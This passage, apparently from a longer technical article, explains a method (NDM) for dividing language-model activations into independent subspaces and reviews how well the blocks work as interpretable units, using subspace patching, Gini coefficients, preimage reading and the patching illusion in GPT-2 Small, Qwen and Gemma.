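Splitting also accounts for three-way dependence. By the grouping property, the total correlation of the final blocks is the sum of the mutual informations at all the cuts. If 11 cuts produce 12 blocks and each cut leaves at most 0.1 nats, the total correlation is at most 1.1 nats. Merging gives no such guarantee, because the total correlation can be high even when the mutual information between every pair of blocks is low. However, the first cut, which is the most important, requires an estimate in the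 full space, where nearest-neighbour methods are least reliable.

In a preliminary run on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, four rounds of splitting gave 12 blocks with between 12 and 162 dimensions. The sizes varied more than merging allows, but the results were no better, and training took longer because the search used three rotations for each cut and discarded two. The run used a smaller pool than the best merging runs and half as many steps, so it doesn't settle which approach is better.

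### Clustering a graph of dependence

Szabó and colleagues warn that thresholds are hard to choose and that the output is sensitive to them, and the results for GPT-2 Small support this. They recommend instead putting the dependence between every pair of coordinates in a matrix and clustering the matrix. A clustering algorithm can use a coordinate's links to all the others, whereas a threshold is applied to each pair separately.

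The method of Póczos and colleagues for grouping ICA coordinates works this way and doesn't need the block sizes in advance. It measures the dependence between two coordinates by how strongly they can correlate after each goes through a flexible non-linear function, then divides the graph of these links with a version of the normalized cut algorithm. Normalized cut avoids very lopsided divisions by comparing the strength of the links it cuts with the total strength of each group's links. Minimizing only the strength of the links between groups would again favor one big group.

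Póczos and colleagues simulated ten sources with 30 dimensions in total: four had two dimensions, three had three, two had four and one had five. Many were uniform distributions over shapes such as letters of the alphabet. The researchers mixed the sources over time and spread them over 60 channels. Before running ICA, they removed the dependence on earlier time steps and reduced the data to 30 dimensions. The method found the right size for each source, but the sources were exactly independent by design, so the graph had clear gaps between its groups.

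The face images were a harder case, because nobody knows how many independent parts a face has. Póczos and colleagues had to set the number of groups themselves, and the algorithm only assigned coordinates to them. Huang and Hahn suggest a similar option for NDM, merging until a chosen number of blocks remains. This number is easier to understand than the threshold it replaces, but the researcher still has to choose it.

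## Testing whether the subspaces work as units of interpretation

Independence is a property of a sample of activations. For the resulting blocks to be useful in interpreting the network, each should also hold one kind of content, and later layers should use that content. Independence guarantees neither condition. For example, a 32-dimensional block of random noise that no later layer used would be independent of every other block, but it would not help explain how the network works.

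A search for subspaces can take into account whether the network uses them. Chormai and colleagues score each block by multiplying the activation inside it by the model's response to small changes there, so a block gets a score of zero if it doesn't affect the prediction. NDM uses only activations to find blocks, so researchers have to test afterwards whether the network uses them.

### Patching one block at a time

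Huang and Hahn test this with *subspace patching*, which replaces an activation's part in one subspace with its value from another input. They start with a clean input and a corrupted one that differs in a single piece of information:

1. Run the model on the clean input and record its output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and store the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run it on the clean input again up to the same layer and token. Rotate both activations with R, overwrite one block of the clean activation with the same block of the corrupted one, and rotate the result back with Rᵀ.
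4. Let the model finish, and measure how far its output has moved from the first run.

Steps 3 and 4 are then repeated for every block. If a single block holds the information, only that block should have much effect.

One test uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with a number above 32. The corrupted input has 1701 instead of 1732. NDM had divided the activations of layer 9 (counting from 0) into 13 blocks. Patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the total probability of valid answers by 0.297. Patching the next most important block lowered it by 0.054, and patching each of the other eleven lowered it by at most 0.019.

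Huang and Hahn summarize such a list with the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For S blocks with effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S, it is

G = (sum of |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| over all i and j) / (2S × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_S)).

It is 0 if all the effects are equal and 1 − 1/S if one block has the whole effect, so the maximum for 13 blocks is 0.92. The 13 effects above give 0.72. After looking at several such lists, Huang and Hahn decided that a value above 0.6 is satisfactory. Around 0.5, several blocks share the effect, and below 0.3 the effect is not really concentrated.

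A partition can also score well just because its blocks differ in size or variance. A very large block will contain most kinds of information. In the partition of layer 4, effects exactly proportional to block size would give a Gini coefficient of 0.28. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension. But principal component analysis can put most of the variance into a few small blocks, which would then contain a lot of every kind of information for their size. So they compute a third version, dividing each effect by the block's variance.

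### Five tests on known mechanisms in GPT-2 Small

The year test relies on work by Hanna and colleagues that traced how GPT-2 Small handles such sentences. The other four tests use a mechanism that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022, for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. It first stores at each token what the previous token was. At the second "John", it retrieves the position of the first "John". At the end of the sentence, it collects the repeated name and its position, avoids that name and copies the other one.

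For the tests of the previous token and of position, the corrupted input swaps the two names in the opening clause. For the test of the name, it swaps them throughout, so Mary is the giver but the repeated name is still the second of the two. Huang and Hahn measure how much the patch reduces the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the right and the wrong name. They average this over 1,000 prompts with many different names, so a high Gini coefficient requires the same block to matter whichever names appear.

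They chose each patching layer to come after all the attention heads that gather the information and before any that use it. If they patched too early, a later head could write the original information back, and if they patched too late, some heads would already have read it. The table gives NDM's results.

| Information changed | Layer | Gini of raw effects | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
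|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Position of the repeated name, at its second mention | 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Position of the repeated name, at the end of the sentence | 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| The repeated name itself, at the end of the sentence | 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Last two digits of the starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The value for the previous token is close to the highest possible, which is 0.91 because layer 4 has 11 blocks. The weak result is for the name at the end of the sentence, where the raw effect is spread over several blocks.

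Averaged over all 15 numbers, the partitions compare as follows:

| Partition | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clustered sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the smallest blocks | 0.38 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the largest blocks | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Single sparse-autoencoder features don't suit this kind of patching. Changing the previous token from "John" to "Mary" would mean switching one feature off and another on, and the "John" feature would do nothing in sentences about other people. So Huang and Hahn grouped the features by similarity and turned each group into a subspace. The subspaces had to be orthogonal, so each group lost any directions that earlier groups had taken, which may have put this baseline at a disadvantage.

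NDM's lead over the feature clusters comes almost entirely from the two normalized versions. On raw effects, NDM averages 0.69 and the clusters 0.68. The clusters have larger raw effects on both tests at layer 8, with 0.73 against 0.63 for position and 0.74 against 0.50 for the name. Dividing by dimension gives NDM an average of 0.71 and the clusters 0.42. The feature clusters concentrate the information about as well as NDM, but in subspaces that are large for the amount of information they hold.

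NDM's 0.71 is the highest score among the 24 settings that Huang and Hahn tried on these tests. The lowest was 0.52 and the average was 0.63. Tuning doesn't explain NDM's lead over the feature clusters, because Huang and Hahn also chose the best of several settings for the clusters, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings beat that result. But four of the five tests use one type of sentence, and all five use one small model. No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026, though Huang and Hahn have released their code and trained rotations.

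Concentrating information in one block can also make patching that block disproportionately effective. In the previous-token test, patching NDM's most important block changed the logit difference by 3.60, and patching the next changed it by 0.03. In the original coordinates, the effects of all 11 blocks add up to only 2.04, although together the blocks contain the same activation. This is probably because the token an attention head attends to depends on how its scores compare, and changing a small share of the information behind those scores may not change which token that is.

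### Concentrated is not the same as pure

A high Gini coefficient means that one block holds most of a variable. The block may hold other variables too. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, treat these as separate questions and measure four things with classifiers:

- *retention*, how well a classifier can read the concept from the subspace;
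- *leakage*, how well a classifier can still read it from the rest of the space;
- *purity*, how badly a classifier does when it tries to read a different concept from the subspace;
- *interference*, how much removing the subspace harms the reading of that other concept.

They applied these measures to biographies processed by the language model BERT, with gender and profession as the concepts. The gender subspaces found by logistic regression and by LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, both had the highest possible retention. But after they removed the logistic-regression subspace, a new classifier could still predict gender from what was left, while removing the LEACE subspace left almost no gender information. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so a subspace that predicts a concept well may not be the only one that does.

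An objective based on independence helps reduce leakage. If one block and the rest of the space both determine a person's gender, they share up to 1 bit, which is included in the total correlation. A search that reached exact independence would leave no information duplicated across blocks. NDM's blocks can be far from independent, because its merging threshold can leave a few bits shared between two of them.

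Making blocks independent of each other doesn't make each one pure. A block can hold two unrelated variables and still be independent of all the others. The GPT-2 tests wouldn't reveal this because each test changes only one variable. A test of purity has to change two variables in turn and check that a block responds to only one of them.

### Memory against context in larger models

Huang and Hahn ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt first states something false, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and later begins the same sentence again without the last word. The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the text. Two corrupted prompts each disable one of these routes:

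- Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name disables memory, because the model knows nothing about the invented person. It can still copy from the text.
- Replacing only the first mention disables copying, because the name in the last sentence no longer matches an earlier one. The model can still use its memory.

The invented names had as many tokens as the real ones, so their positions lined up. The researchers kept only prizewinners whose field the model knew, which left 552 for Qwen and 719 for Gemma. They patched one block at all tokens at once because nobody had worked out where in the prompt the two mechanisms operate.

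Without patching, Qwen copied the false answer about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional block at layer 11 from the prompt with both names replaced made the model copy every time, as did patching the whole activation from that prompt. Patching the same block from the other corrupted prompt did not change how often the model answered from memory. A 64-dimensional block affected only copying. Gemma also had blocks that mainly affected either copying or answering from memory. In the baseline partitions, a block that affected one usually affected the other too.

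This is good evidence that the blocks separate two uses of information, and it comes from models larger than GPT-2 Small. It is weaker evidence of what the blocks contain. Huang and Hahn warn that a block important for memory might hold the name that the model looks up rather than the fact it retrieves, and a block important for copying might only signal that a name has occurred before. The test also covers only one layer per model, which they chose after preliminary experiments. They tried several merging settings for each model and kept the best.

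### Reading a block from its preimages

To find out what a block contains, Huang and Hahn look at *preimages*. The preimage of an activation is the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation. If those inputs have only one thing in common, the activation probably represents that thing. The method is called InversionView, and they apply it to one block at a time:

1. Run GPT-2 Small on 4,000 texts, half of them ordinary documents and half prompts from the tests, and store the roughly 1.18 million activations.
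2. Take one activation to interpret and keep only its part in the chosen block.
3. Find all stored activations whose parts in that block point in nearly the same direction, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.85.
4. Read the texts they came from and look for what they share.

For a single occurrence of the word "a" at layer 4, the matching texts shared a different property in each of four blocks. In one block, the current token was "a". In the others, the previous token was "under", the token was near position 118, or the text was about licences and permissions. A search in the whole space would have to match all of these properties at once, and even a million activations would contain few such matches.

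The contents of all 11 blocks at layer 4 were:

| Blocks | Dimensions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 128, 128, 96, 96 and 64 | The current token and sometimes a few before it |
| 4 | 64 | Whether the current token has occurred before |
| 6 | 64 | The previous token |
| 7 | 32 | Position in the text |
| 8 | 32 | The topic |
| 9 and 10 | 32 each | Unclear |

Block 6 had an effect of 3.60 in the previous-token test, so two quite different methods agree on what it does. This agreement is the strongest evidence that an NDM block can be a variable of the network. At layer 9, the important block in the year test held a token that the model had copied from earlier in the text. In ordinary documents it held word fragments and nouns as well as years, so its function is more general than the test suggested.

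The first row of the table is less encouraging. Its five blocks, which together have 512 of the 768 dimensions, all hold the immediate context, with small differences. When the token is the name "John", block 1 records that exact name, while block 0 records that the token is a first name and that other names came before it. These blocks can't be independent, because both depend heavily on the current token. NDM allows two blocks of 128 dimensions to share 10.2 nats. A token chosen uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would carry 10.8 nats, and a token in real text carries less because common words dominate, so two large blocks could both identify the current token without being merged.

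A block's content can also change with the input. Block 4 records repetition if the current token is fairly rare and has occurred before, and otherwise mostly records the token itself. Huang and Hahn suggest that the block may have a default content that a special signal overwrites, or that NDM has failed to separate two variables.

In Qwen, they used preimages to examine the two blocks that mattered most for answers from memory. One contained information about the phrase the model had just read, such as the fact that a named person is an economist. The other contained information about the last person the model had recognized, even several words later. They propose that the model retrieves a fact into the first block and that attention then passes it to a block like the second at later tokens, but they haven't tested this directly.

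Reading preimages involves judgement. Huang and Hahn lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 for some activations to get enough examples, and they don't report how often independent readers would agree on a block's content. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the method can't find a variable that a block stores as the length of its activation.

### Independent blocks that nobody could read

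Independence does not seem to be enough to make a block interpretable. At layer 9, Huang and Hahn could not interpret four of the 13 blocks, and these four tended to be quite independent of the rest.

This may be partly because a block can't share more information than it contains, so a block that contains very little is automatically close to independent. Low mutual information can therefore mean that a block holds a separate variable or that it holds almost nothing.

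Some of the unreadable blocks have an unusual shape. In block 9 at layer 4, almost all activations point the same way and differ mainly in length. The length is usually between 10 and 50, but about 2,000 for the end-of-text token. An unreadable block at layer 9 has a similar shape. That block and another unreadable one hold about 40% of the layer's variance in 64 dimensions, although neither had much effect in the year test.

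*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have enormous values along one direction, and other tokens attend to those tokens. This direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the ten models studied, and 97% in GPT-2. It may explain why some of NDM's blocks have a single dominant direction, but nobody has checked. Removing the direction before training sparse autoencoders made their most important features much more reproducible, and the same step would be easy to try with NDM.

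The model may use a block even when we can't interpret it. A block at layer 8 has the same one-directional shape, and it had the largest effect in the test of position at the end of the sentence (2.31, compared with 0.78 for the second largest). In those prompts it must carry the position of the repeated name. Huang and Hahn suspect it may be a more general signal not to attend to some part of the text, which would be hard to recognize from examples of that text.

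Variance is also a poor guide to how much the model uses a subspace. In the layer 6 test, one of the principal-component partitions put the 32 highest-variance directions in a single block. That block held 78% of the variance but accounted for only 4% of the total effect.

### The patching illusion

Patching a subspace can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion.

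Their explanation needs only two dimensions. Suppose the horizontal coordinate is 1 for one prompt and −1 for another, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the vertical coordinate, but it is always 0 in normal use, so the model gets no information from this plane. Now suppose a researcher patches from the first prompt, at (1, 0), into the second, at (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference along the diagonal is √2, so the patch adds (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The vertical coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal encodes the difference between the prompts and that the model uses it.

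Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small with the same sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the output, on an MLP layer. The resulting direction seemed to encode the position of a name, but earlier work had shown that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Wu and colleagues later disputed their interpretation of the result.

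Huang and Hahn argue that their tests should be safe because NDM doesn't optimize the patching effect, the tests take place in the residual stream, and preimages provide a separate check.

The argument from the objective is the most convincing. In the example, the coordinates along the two diagonals are always equal, so they share 1 bit of information. The horizontal and vertical coordinates share none, because one of them is constant. Minimizing dependence therefore selects the original axes over the misleading diagonal.

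*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides more support for this. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have a large effect favors such parts. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

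NDM has no such incentive during training. Huang and Hahn chose the settings by their patching results, but the Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the effects are, not how large, and choosing among 24 settings leaves little room to exploit it. In the year test, all 13 effects have the same sign, so there is no evidence that blocks cancel each other. Huang and Hahn don't report the effect of patching the whole activation in the GPT-2 tests, which would still be useful to know. They report it for Qwen, but there the rate is 100% for both the block and the whole activation, and a rate can't go higher, so any excess effect from the block wouldn't show.

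This protection is weaker for rare kinds of text. NDM measures dependence over ordinary documents, which contain very few sentences like those in the tests. Suppose a yes/no variable matters in one token out of a thousand and is inactive in the rest. If a partition copied it into two blocks, as the diagonals do, the copying would add only about 0.009 nats of shared information between the blocks, which no practical estimate would detect. The training loss would hardly change either. NDM could therefore have a misleading split for a particular task even if its blocks are nearly independent overall.

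The argument from the residual stream is weaker. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because an MLP layer has many directions that don't affect later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. The residual stream has no such built-in excess of dimensions, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects there too. At most of the places they tested, patching the subspace found by distributed alignment search had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. It sometimes had an effect even where patching the whole activation had no significant one. The method used to choose a subspace seems to matter more than which part of the network the subspace is in.

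Preimages are a check for the previous token, because a reader could have used them to identify the block without patching. They don't help with the position test at layer 8, because Huang and Hahn could not interpret the block with the largest effect there.

### Other units

NDM assumes that one set of orthogonal blocks fits every input. Several methods from 2026 drop part of that assumption.

*From Directions to Regions* divides activation space into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, each with a centre and its own 10-dimensional subspace. Some regions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose subspace separated different uses of the word. Others were broad, such as one for films, whose subspace separated genres. The method beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks that tested locating a variable, and often came close to distributed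 alignment search. Moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model's output better than sparse-autoencoder features did in most settings.

Regions suit variables that exist only in some contexts, such as film genre, because a global block for such a variable would be unused nearly all the time. The block at layer 4 that switches between repetition and the current token may also mean that one fixed set of axes is too rigid for GPT-2. But a fixed partition lets a researcher work out from the weights alone which blocks each attention head reads and which it writes to. Huang and Hahn hope to use this to connect blocks across layers and describe a mechanism once for all inputs. With regions, the description would have to change whenever an activation moved to another region.

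Saha and colleagues keep the global blocks but question whether they should be at right angles. They train two blocks on pairs of examples that share one property and differ in another, then look up each example's nearest neighbours in each block. In an image model, neighbours in the style block shared the example's style 7 times as often as neighbours in the content block when the transformation was a rotation, and 16 times as often when it could also stretch and skew the space. The corresponding ratios for content were 2.6 and 5.3. The rotation therefore separated style from content, but less cleanly than the more flexible transformation.

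Requiring subspaces to be orthogonal reduces performance much less in a language model. Saha and colleagues scored each block by its relative advantage over the other at finding the right kind of sentence, where 1 is best. For grammar, a rotation scored 0.85 and the more flexible transformation 0.94. For meaning, the scores were 0.67 and 0.66. These results are moderately encouraging for NDM, although the blocks came from labelled pairs and the test measured similarity rather than any effect on the model's output. Shai and colleagues propose another test of orthogonality that would also work for known variables in a language model. If the variables' subspaces are orthogonal, their effective dimensions should add up to the effective dimension of all the variables together.

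*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also splits each activation into orthogonal parts, but it uses four and orders them by how close they are to the model's own prediction. The four parts reconstruct the activation exactly. Any complete set of orthogonal blocks would do the same, including a random one, so exact reconstruction is no evidence that the blocks are meaningful. In vision models, Fel, Kowal and Byun found that most concepts take up several dimensions, which supports using subspaces as units but doesn't support any particular way of choosing them.

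*From Directions to Regions* cites NDM as part of a wider move towards subspaces, and says it is an open problem how to turn such structure into practical tools for decomposition and steering. The two methods' scores can't be compared yet, because one method was scored on mechanisms in GPT-2 Small and the other on benchmarks for larger models. But both already have results for Gemma-2-2B, so researchers could run them on the same layer and tasks. That would show how much, if anything, a single global partition loses by using the same axes for every text.
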